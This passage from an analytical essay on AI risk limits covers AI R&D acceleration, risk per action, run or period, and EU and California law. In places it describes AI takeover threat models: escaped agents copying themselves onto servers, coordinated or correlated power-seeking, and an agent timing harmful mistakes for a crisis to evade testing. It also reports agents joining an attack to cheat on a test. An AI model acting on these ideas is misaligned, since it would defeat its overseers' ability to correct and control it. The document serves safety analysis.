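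Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. If she is right, each researcher could do 300 days of work at the old speed during a 30-day outside review. METR's own assessment took 11 weeks. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made about 21 weeks' worth of progress in that time.

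METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also said that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could happen soon.

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in the documents for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. As *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains, a developer meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would have brought in two. Automated research must also plausibly account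 for a substantial part of this progress, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

A single model can also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, says that the model does not seem close to this and that Anthropic does not think it has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. As Zinner notes, the two documents can both be true, because the first assesses one model and the filing assesses a period in which that model is one of several.

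Fast progress is not harmful in itself, so passing the threshold does not show that the stakes have already become unacceptable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Faster progress does leave the company less time to correct mistakes, and it may reach more dangerous capabilities sooner.

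### The first critical try

Some alignment researchers worry most about the "first critical try", when people must get alignment right because they will not be able to learn from a failure. Carlsmith's interpretation ties this to the first time that AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Until then, no AI could carry out a takeover, but afterwards people are safe from one only if the AIs don't choose to carry it out.

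Carlsmith thinks some of the alarm about critical tries comes from confusion. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because anyone who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, since poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get hard technical problems right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Having a single critical try also doesn't rule out learning from smaller failures, such as when an AI is caught in a failed attempt to take over. The serious worry is that people won't learn enough about AIs in safer conditions, especially if the AIs are working against their efforts to learn. A model that behaves well only while it has no good opportunity to misbehave would create this problem.

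Carlsmith then distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage:

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents coordinate an attempt | Rely less on some AI agents to restrain others, and stop agents from coordinating |
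| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Hard to prevent, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long time, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next ones occur |

An agent can gain any of these advantages without changing. Suppose companies and armies come to depend on AI agents to defend them against other AI agents. Each agent has the same abilities and permissions as last year, but together they now hold more power than anyone who might oppose them. Carlsmith thinks this is likely to happen eventually if AI development continues unabated, because people may need one superintelligent AI to keep another in check. Even then, the agents might be unable to coordinate, because they might have no channel that people weren't watching.

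Counting stakes per decision would partly miss this change. With a unilateral advantage, a single decision may be enough for a takeover, so ρ is enormous. With the other kinds of advantage, each agent's contribution may be small. If the agents are copies of one model, the early moves in a joint takeover also get low scores, as the deletion of a backup does. The number of bad actions needed for disaster, which Buhl and colleagues call Z, would be a better guide. A period becomes dangerous when the agents can reach Z before anyone stops them.

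The difference between short and long windows depends on how quickly people can respond. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from an AI company and starting to copy itself onto servers in one country, and a second agent later doing the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second happens, but if they are a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once.

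A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Suppose that people lose control for good if five escaped agents are ever at large at the same time, that agents escape independently at an average rate of two a year, and that stopping each one takes 30 days. The chance that at least five are at large at any given moment is then about one in a million. If stopping each one takes a year, the chance is about 5 percent. If it takes 30 days but a war has made escapes 50 times as common, the chance a month into the war is about 91 percent, even though no agent has communicated with any other.

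A first attempt could bring on such a period. Other agents might join in because they expect it to succeed, or because they expect tighter controls if it fails. Carlsmith wrote this in 2024, and one reader objected that it was hopeless to predict the behaviour of AI agents from pure reasoning, since nobody worries that Siri will coordinate to give everyone wrong directions. The objection was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have joined an attack that others had begun. Those agents mostly wanted to cheat on a test, so the episode is evidence that agents can coordinate, but not that they want to take over.

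Another reader suggested that people might lose meaningful control before any AI gains a decisive advantage, because as AI becomes more capable, people would have to give up too much to keep it under human control. Decisions would move to AIs one at a time, as in Christiano's example of delegation, so the period would be critical even without a takeover attempt.

### Recognising the period in time

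Assigning stakes to periods is not much use if people recognize a dangerous one only after it ends. Carlsmith warns that we won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. It may not have a clear beginning, since an AI's chance of succeeding in a takeover could rise gradually from one generation of models to the next. If the chance goes from 0.1 percent to 1 percent to 10 percent, people could reasonably disagree about which generation was the first critical try.

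The record at Anthropic supports the objection. When the company first filed its papers on October 26, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner compared the versions and found that, a week later, the company had added that this had already happened. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Even with hindsight and private data, the experts did not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR found it plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

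In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that so many people found METR's estimate surprising. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration had been obvious for some time and that AI companies had been saying so. If so, experts gave the available signs too little weight. The signs may also become harder to read, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

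Part of the trouble is that a new model can score above the trend only after the research that produced it is finished. Anthropic's policy deals with this by letting the company act on what it expects, but outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could presumably use the same freedom to forecast very little acceleration.

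Many crises are much easier to recognise. People know when a war has started or when depositors are queuing outside a bank, and an AI's operator can react the same day. The operator doesn't have to be sure. Suppose extra human checks cost a bank $100,000 a week and would prevent an expected loss of $5 million in a week with a run. The checks are worth paying for whenever the chance of a run is above 2 percent. But a bank that followed this rule would often add checks when no run followed, and after enough quiet weeks its staff might start to approve payments without reading them.

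Carlsmith's better answer is to try to prevent the most dangerous periods. If no single AI is ever able to take over the world, nobody has to recognise the moment when one could. He considers this plausible and worth working towards. Power, including power that comes from AI, would have to remain widely distributed, and defensive technology would have to keep improving. He is less hopeful about preventing coordinated takeovers, although tools that are not agents could help restrain AIs, and people can limit how agents communicate. Short-term correlation is even harder to avoid. Very fast progress makes all of this more difficult, because one AI might pull far ahead before the rest of the world could respond.

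### One bad week in a year

Because ρ is a maximum over all steps, a one-week bank run determines ρ for the payments agent's whole year. The agent then counts as high-stakes even on quiet days, when it can do hardly any harm. Applied strictly, the rule would make almost every long deployment high-stakes, since almost every long period includes a crisis.

A natural fix is to give each step its own harm bound, ρ[t], equal to the stakes of the decision at that step. The most damage the agent can do before correction is then the sum ρ[t] + ρ[t+1] + … over the next k decisions, instead of ρk. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 batches of payments a week and its developers correct it at the end of each week. One bad decision can cost the bank $200 in an ordinary week and $200,000 during the run.

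| Most damage the agent could do | With a single ρ | With ρ[t] |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary week | $200 million | $200,000 |
| In the week of the run | $200 million | $200 million |
| In the whole year | $10.4 billion | $210.2 million |

The single ρ overstates the danger of an ordinary week by a factor of 1,000 and the danger of the whole year by a factor of almost 50. With ρ[t], the bank can let the agent work alone for most of the year and supervise it closely when necessary.

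Averages have the opposite fault, because they give every decision equal weight. Suppose the agent handles 52,000 batches in the year and gets ten badly wrong, for a success rate of 99.98 percent. The ten mistakes cost at most $2,000 if they all occur in an ordinary week, but they can cost $2 million if they occur during the run. The success rate is the same in both cases. Weighting each mistake by ρ[t] would distinguish the two cases, and it would also show that a year of calm weeks provides very little evidence about the week that matters most. This is consistent with Christiano's case for relying on averages, which applies only when the stakes are low.

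Whether to use the maximum or the varying bound depends partly on what kind of failure the bank fears. Honest mistakes happen at random, and ten of them in a year would cost at most about $40,000 on average, because most would fall in quiet weeks. An agent that wanted to do harm could wait for the run and do up to $2 million of damage with ten actions. If the bank fears such an agent, the maximum is the right measure for deciding whether to leave an agent in place all year.

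ρ[t] can also be high before the crisis begins. Suppose that in March the agent cancels the bank's emergency credit line, that a new one takes six months to arrange, and that the run starts in June. Even an agent that was perfectly aligned from then on could not repair the damage in time. The stakes of the March decision therefore include part of the cost of the run. Someone who looked only at conditions in March would miss this, so the bank has to consider how long each kind of damage takes to repair and what might happen in the meantime.

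The agent may also be able to cause a crisis. If delaying a few payments in a quiet week could start a bank run, that week is not low-stakes. Classifying weeks as high-stakes or low-stakes is therefore safe only when the agent has little influence over whether a crisis follows.

The varying bound lowers the danger only if somebody acts on it. The bank could decide in advance that people will approve every batch once withdrawals pass a certain level. At three minutes a batch, 1,000 batches would take 50 hours, which two employees could manage in a week if the bank still employed people who knew how to check them. Somebody other than the agent would also have to count the withdrawals.

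## Three models judged by decision, deployment and period

Whether a model counts as safe can depend on the unit to which a company applies its risk limit. In an invented example, an agent works in 12-hour runs and takes 10,000 actions in each. The company resets the agent's surroundings after every run, as in the sealed datacentre that Buhl and colleagues describe, so mistakes do not carry over to the next. The company tolerates a 0.1 percent chance of an unacceptable outcome, the example threshold that Clymer and colleagues use, but has not decided whether this limit applies to a single action, a single run (the deployment in this example) or a period of 1,000 runs, which last 500 days at two runs a day.

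The company is considering three models. Model A gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong, independently of its other actions, and the unacceptable outcome occurs only if it makes Z mistakes in the same run. Model B makes hardly any mistakes, but a single one causes the unacceptable outcome. Where a catastrophic action is available, B takes it once in every 100 million actions. Model C never makes a mistake in calm times, but it causes the unacceptable outcome in half of all crises, and the chance of a crisis is 2 percent a year.

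### Working out the chances

The number of mistakes that A makes in a run follows a binomial distribution with 10,000 trials and a probability of 0.001. When there are many trials and few mistakes, the Poisson distribution is almost identical and easier to use. It needs only the average number of mistakes, λ, which here is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance of exactly j mistakes is then

e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!

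For j = 25 this gives 0.0029 percent. Adding the chances of 26, 27 and more mistakes brings the total to 0.0047 percent, so if Z is 25, A is well within the limit for one run. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of the unacceptable outcome is 1 − (1 − 0.000047)^1000, or 4.6 percent. If Z is 10, an average run contains enough mistakes to cause that outcome, and the chance in a single run is 54 percent. The company could approve A for one run if Z were at least 22, and for 1,000 runs if Z were at least 29.

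Model B takes 10,000 actions per run, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of being catastrophic, so the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 percent per run. In 1,000 runs B takes 10 million actions, and the expected number of catastrophic ones is 0.1. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. This is slightly below 10 percent because a few periods would include more than one catastrophic action. The gap between the expected number and the chance of at least one grows as the expected number rises. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once in a million. It averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63 percent.

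Model C has a 2 percent chance of facing a crisis in a given year and a 50 percent chance of failing if it does, so its chance of failure is 1 percent a year, or about 1.4 percent over 500 days.

If the company applies the same 0.1 percent to every unit, it gets these verdicts:

| Model | One action | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if harm needs 25 mistakes | 0 (pass) | 0.005% (pass) | 4.6% (fail) |
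| A, if harm needs 10 mistakes | 0 (pass) | 54% (fail) | almost 100% (fail) |
| B, catastrophic action available | 0.000001% (pass) | 0.01% (pass) | 9.5% (fail) |
| B, no catastrophic action available | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) |
| C, starting in calm times | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) | 1.4% (fail) |

The zeros for A in the first column mean that none of its mistakes is enough on its own to cause the unacceptable outcome. If Z is 25, B is about twice as likely as A to cause that outcome over 1,000 runs, even though A makes mistakes 100,000 times as often. A company that compared only error rates would reject A first.

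### Converting the limit

It is not surprising that every model passes when the company judges single actions. A model that caused a catastrophe in 0.1 percent of its actions would cause about 10,000 of them in 1,000 runs. A consistent company would choose a limit for the whole period and work out what it implies for the smaller units. A 0.1 percent chance over 10 million actions comes to about 1 in 10 billion per action:

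| Unit | Limit | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| One run | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One action | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

B now fails in every row by a factor of about 100. For a model like B, the company can use any of the units and get the same result, as long as it converts the limit to that unit.

Other industries already set risk limits for a specific unit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For an agent that takes 7.3 million actions a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would equal about 1 in 73 billion per action. A plant-year also covers only one plant, so a similar limit for AI would have to specify whether it covers one copy of a model or all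 of them. If it covered 100 copies together, the limit per action would be 100 times stricter.

The conversion works for B because each catastrophic action does its full harm by itself and is equally likely at every step. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a similar assumption about agents' failures in general. If the chance of failing stays constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

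Real agents may not fit this pattern. Ord later concluded that their failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, can't establish whether this is true. Even if the failure rate were constant within each task, it would be higher for some tasks than others, and averaging across tasks would make it seem to fall. Running the same task several times provides more information. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all runs of a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. A company therefore can't safely use an average failure rate measured on one mix of tasks to estimate the risk for a different mix.

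For A, the company can convert between risk per run and risk per period, because the runs are independent and the reset removes earlier mistakes. The limit of 1 in 1,000 for the period becomes 1 in a million per run. If Z is 25, A's chance is about 1 in 21,000 per run, so A fails whether it is judged by run or by period.

The conversion doesn't work below the level of the run. No single mistake by A causes the unacceptable outcome, so A passes even at 1 in 10 billion, whether Z is 25 or 10. The company could instead count every mistake as a failure, but then A would fail by a factor of 10 million in both cases. A would still fail if harm required 1,000 mistakes in a run, even though it would then be practically harmless. The error rate per action is the same in all these cases because it doesn't measure how mistakes add up.

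Someone could divide A's risk per run by 10,000 and call the result, about 1 in 200 million, its risk per action. Multiplying by 10,000 would give back the correct risk per run, but only because the person had already analysed the whole run. The average would also match the risk of almost none of the individual actions. The first 24 actions of a run cannot complete the harm, while an action that follows exactly 24 mistakes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Christiano's definition of stakes reflects this difference because it attributes the harm to the mistake that completes it.

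With C, a company that measures actions in calm times will find no failures, and a stricter limit per action won't change that. Including crises in the average can cause the opposite error. Suppose that when C fails in a crisis, it takes 1,000 harmful actions. Since this happens in 1 percent of years, C takes ten harmful actions a year on average, or about 1.4 per million. If harmful actions were independent, at least one would almost certainly occur every year, but with C, 99 years in 100 would pass without any.

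Averages fail in the same way whenever a hidden condition affects many actions at once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. An agent needs to complete two dangerous steps, and each succeeds exactly when the same hidden condition holds. If the condition holds 1 percent of the time, each step succeeds 1 percent of the time. The chance that both succeed is also 1 percent, because the condition that allows the first step also allows the second. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly give 1 in 10,000.

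The company could set a separate limit for crises. If it tolerates a 0.1 percent chance of failure a year and expects a crisis in 2 percent of years, the model may fail in at most 5 percent of crises. Model C fails in 50 percent of them. This is still a judgement by period, since the company has to estimate how often crises occur to calculate the 5 percent.

### When A's mistakes come together

A's figures depend heavily on the assumption that its mistakes are independent. In every row of the next table, A still gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong on average, and only the pattern of mistakes changes.

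| Pattern of mistakes | Chance per run if Z = 25 | Chance per run if Z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005% | 54% |
| In batches of 5 | 5.3% | 59% |
| In batches of 25 | 33% | 33% |
| In batches of 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Independent, but one task in ten has 11 times the error rate of the others | 10% | 13% |
| Timed to do the most harm | 40% | 100% |

Mistakes might come in batches because the agent misreads an instruction and then repeats the error. With batches of 5, an average run has two batches, and 25 mistakes require five. The chance of five or more batches is 5.3 percent, over 1,000 times the figure for independent mistakes. A therefore fails the test for a single run, although its error rate has not changed. The row with different tasks shows that mistakes can also cluster without influencing one another if some tasks are much harder than others.

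The last row comes from dividing the average number of mistakes per run by 25. If A averages 10 mistakes a run, at most 40 percent of its runs can contain 25 or more. An agent that wanted to do harm could reach this maximum by making exactly 25 mistakes in those runs and none in the rest. Buhl and colleagues assume this worst case.

Grouping mistakes can also reduce the risk. If Z is 10, an average run contains enough mistakes to do harm, so putting them in batches of 100 leaves most runs without any. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. In their simplest example, a system relies on two beliefs, each of which is wrong 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the system fails 4 percent of the time when failure requires both beliefs to be wrong, and 36 percent of the time when one wrong belief is enough. If the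 beliefs are always wrong together, it fails 20 percent of the time in either case. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk when harm needs several errors and overstates it when a single error is enough, as with B.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that one error makes others more likely later in the same run. In one study of a coding agent, edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. However, in another experiment, a model's later accuracy fell when researchers inserted wrong answers into its history, which suggests that the errors themselves cause some of the later ones.

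Agents can also correct their mistakes, which the example ignores. If A repaired half of them before they counted, the average would fall from 10 to 5, and the chance of reaching Z = 10 from 54 to about 3 percent. Wang and colleagues' own results were less encouraging when they used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of these runs, evidence against the original error appeared before the failure, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample includes only failures, it provides little evidence of how often agents recover and succeed.

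Adding a second or third copy of a model to check the work helps less than it would if the copies made independent errors. Beaumaster and Schrater tested how well language models inferred what their teammates would do in cooperative tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 percent of the time, and the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate was 9 percent. With independent errors, that chance would have been about 0.15 percent. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time, and the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate was 16 percent.

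Using different models might not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a system of three agents for sorting cases by urgency, in which the agents erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers list possible shared causes of failure, such as similar training data or an attack that affects both an agent and its monitors, and show that each is unlikely.

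### What a tester would have to show

A tester can estimate A's error rate fairly quickly, since 100,000 actions should contain about 100 mistakes. But the estimate has to be accurate, because if the true rate is 1.3 in 1,000 instead of 1, the chance of 25 mistakes in a run rises from 0.005 percent to 0.2 percent, which is enough for A to fail.

The tester also has to record whole runs to find out how the mistakes are distributed. The number of mistakes per run averages about 10, and its variance would also be about 10 if the mistakes were independent, but 50 if they came in batches of 5. A hundred runs would be enough to notice that difference, but they would not reveal an agent that was waiting for a better moment. The tester cannot save time by using short runs either. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps and found that the models became less accurate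 on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Most of this effect seems to have come from the longer lists that the models had to read, so a tester should give A the full task even when scoring only the beginning.

Z is the hardest number to establish. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for it. Suppose the tester is 99 percent sure that Z is 25 but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 10. The chance of the unacceptable outcome in a run is then about 0.55 percent, more than five times the limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that Z is 10, so measuring A's error rate further would not help.

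Testing the reset also matters because, without it, the chance that A had made 25 mistakes would be 16 percent after two runs and 84 percent after three. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how much such a detail can change what a test means. An agent has to complete four steps to do harm, and it fails ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing all four steps is at most 1 percent over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

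The tester could avoid these assumptions by counting bad outcomes instead of mistakes. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the "rule of three", under which a tester who sees no failures in S independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/S. Showing that A's chance of a bad outcome is below 0.1 percent per run would therefore take about 3,000 clean runs. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent for the whole period of 1,000 runs would take about 3 million.

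To show that B's rate is below 1 in 10 billion, the tester would need 30 billion clean actions, which would take one copy over 4,000 years and a thousand copies about four years. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a perfect record can show when the tester can run only 100,000 trials. If the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a perfect record less than doubles the odds that the model has half that rate instead. B's rate is more than 1,000 times lower than that threshold.

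More efficient methods could help somewhat. Angell and colleagues alter a model to make harmful outputs more common, then correct for the change mathematically. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but even with a twentyfold reduction, B would still need 1.5 billion test actions. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a test to forecast the risk from up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. In principle, 10,000 test actions might then support a forecast for the 10 million in the company's period, if the test resembled real use. But when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 14 percent of their misuse forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten.

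Kaur recommends using tests that distinguish well between safe and dangerous models rather than running more ordinary prompts. Suppose a method produces harm in 90 percent of attempts on dangerous models and 10 percent of attempts on safe ones. One clean result is then about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in an ordinary test for harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000. For B, it might be easier still to remove the catastrophic action and test whether the agent can regain access to it.

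A report of zero failures has to state what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results from several developers. One OpenAI result is based on repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each of which its model attempted up to 30 times. Zero failures in 1,000 attempts at one task is different evidence from zero failures in 1,000 different tasks, and neither shows much about 1,000 12-hour runs.

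Clean runs in calm times do not show how likely C is to fail in a crisis. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can make a test more like real use but cannot account for changes over time. To show that C fails in fewer than 5 percent of crises, a tester would need about 60 crises without a failure. If the chance of a crisis is 2 percent a year, that would take about 3,000 years. Running more copies would not shorten the wait much, because they would all meet the same crisis. Similar agents can react in step to the same information, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes, so a thousand copies in one bank run may provide little more evidence than a single copy.

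The tester therefore has to simulate crises. Sixty simulations are easy to run, and a model that fails half the time would probably fail in one of the first few. But the simulations have to include whatever makes C fail, and the tester might not know what that is until a real crisis occurs. The estimate of 2 percent a year has to come from other evidence, such as the history of bank failures or wars. If crises were twice as common, the company could accept failures in only 2.5 percent of them, and the tester would need 120 simulations without a failure instead of 60.

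## How laws and company rules assign stakes

The company in that example could choose the unit for its risk limit. Real developers also have to follow laws that already set one, and some have written units into their own safety policies. Under the European Union's AI Act, much depends on what an AI system is for. California's SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover particular models on a particular date.

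A good rule would cover harm that builds up in small amounts, a general model that someone puts to a critical use, and a deployment that becomes more dangerous because conditions around it have changed. A water company could face the last two with a single model if it first used the model to summarise complaints, later let it adjust the chemicals in the supply, and then had to rely on it during a drought.

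### What a system is for and what a model can do

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A system is a finished product, such as a recruitment tool, while a general-purpose model is one that many companies build their products on, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines the purpose by describing what the system is for. A model sold to summarise complaints is therefore not on the list, but it would be if the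 provider sold it as a safety component for water supplies. This comes close to assigning stakes to deployments, though it leaves out the number of copies and the time people need to correct them.

The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, although no single decision by such a tool can cause a catastrophe. "High-risk" in the Act therefore does not mean the same as "high-stakes". Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of women and 1 percent of men. Each mistake deprives one applicant of one job, and the pattern would be visible only in the records of thousands of applications. By classing such tools as high-risk, the Act covers many small harms in the uses it lists.

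The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, should make such patterns easier to find. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. But small harms from a system outside the listed uses can add up without making it high-risk.

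General-purpose models have a class of their own. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the 2024 text presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce risks at EU level, and report serious incidents. A developer can work out the number of operations before releasing a model, whereas nobody could list everything that customers will do with it. The number measures the size of the training run, however, and a more efficient method can produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. (The European Commission can also designate models below the line.)

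One model can fall under both sets of rules. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a software firm builds it into a safety controller for water supplies. The developer has duties for the model and the software firm has duties for the controller. This division is sensible because the developer knows how the model was trained, while the software firm understands the water system. The developer must also give documentation to firms that build on its model, which partly provides the safety case that Barrett and colleagues wanted for their imaginary robot company.

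The water company might instead buy nothing new and connect its complaints assistant to the pumps. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations. The Act therefore covers this change in principle, but the change may be gradual. The assistant might first answer questions about chlorine levels, then recommend doses, and finally enter them itself after an employee clicks "approve". The company has to notice that the system's purpose has changed, and the new duties give it a reason not to.

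The amendment also gives more weight to what providers intend. According to its recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance have none. Lawmakers worried that the old definition left providers uncertain and could make too many systems high-risk. That worry is fair for a smart coffee machine, but the water controller could still poison people even if its provider described it as a tool for saving chemicals. The 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers health and safety, which is a better test of stakes.

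Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, but this ban relies less on intentions. A provider breaks it if either it intends the system to make such images, or they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A company that merely uses a system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the images.

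### A calendar that depends on paperwork

The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, and left the existing duties for general-purpose models alone, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The main dates are now these:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
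| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans, including the one on intimate images |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the developer of the water company's model therefore already has duties, but the rules for high-risk water controllers do not apply for another year. Water supplies have not become any safer, and the European Union's stated reasons for the delay are administrative. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance, which made the rules harder to follow than lawmakers had expected. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

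By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gives the EU more time. Her criticism is compatible with the safety complaint. The rules could be too heavy for a harmless hiring tool and still miss a dangerous controller, because the Act classifies both by the same list of purposes.

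A drought or a war does not change what a system is for, so it does not change the system's class. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, so a careful provider could respond to a crisis, but the crisis would not add other systems to the high-risk list. Lawmakers can amend the rules when the world changes, as they did when they banned "nudification" apps after the apps spread. That ban took effect almost two and a half years after the EU published the original Act. An amendment that slow would come too late for a bank run, which lasts about a week.

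### A single incident in California

SB 53 applies to far fewer companies. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that it covers "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and that a frontier developer counts as "large" if its annual revenue is also above $500 million. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can become a frontier model while it is in use. If a model's initial training took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and online training adds 10²⁴ a month, it passes the threshold in the sixth month, even if its use never changes.

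The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) uses the size of the training run to determine which models it covers, but it measures harm by the single incident. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities with a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. An earlier draft set the first figure at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The incident must also be of a particular kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises the kinds as attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime such as cyberattacks, and loss of control.

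Suppose copies of an agent steal $50,000 from each of 40,000 businesses. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold, but each theft alone is far below it. Whether the thefts meet the threshold therefore depends on what counts as one incident. A court might well treat them as a single incident if they all use the same software flaw over one weekend, but probably not if they are spread over two years, even though the businesses lose just as much. Developers have the same difficulty when they decide whether a tool call or a whole task counts as one decision.

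A large accident might not count under SB 53 either. If the water company's controller poisons 60 people by mistake, the accident passes the casualty threshold, but it is not an attack or a crime, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The water company also has no duties under the law, because those fall on frontier developers. The law is therefore poorly suited to covering a general model that a customer moves into a critical job.

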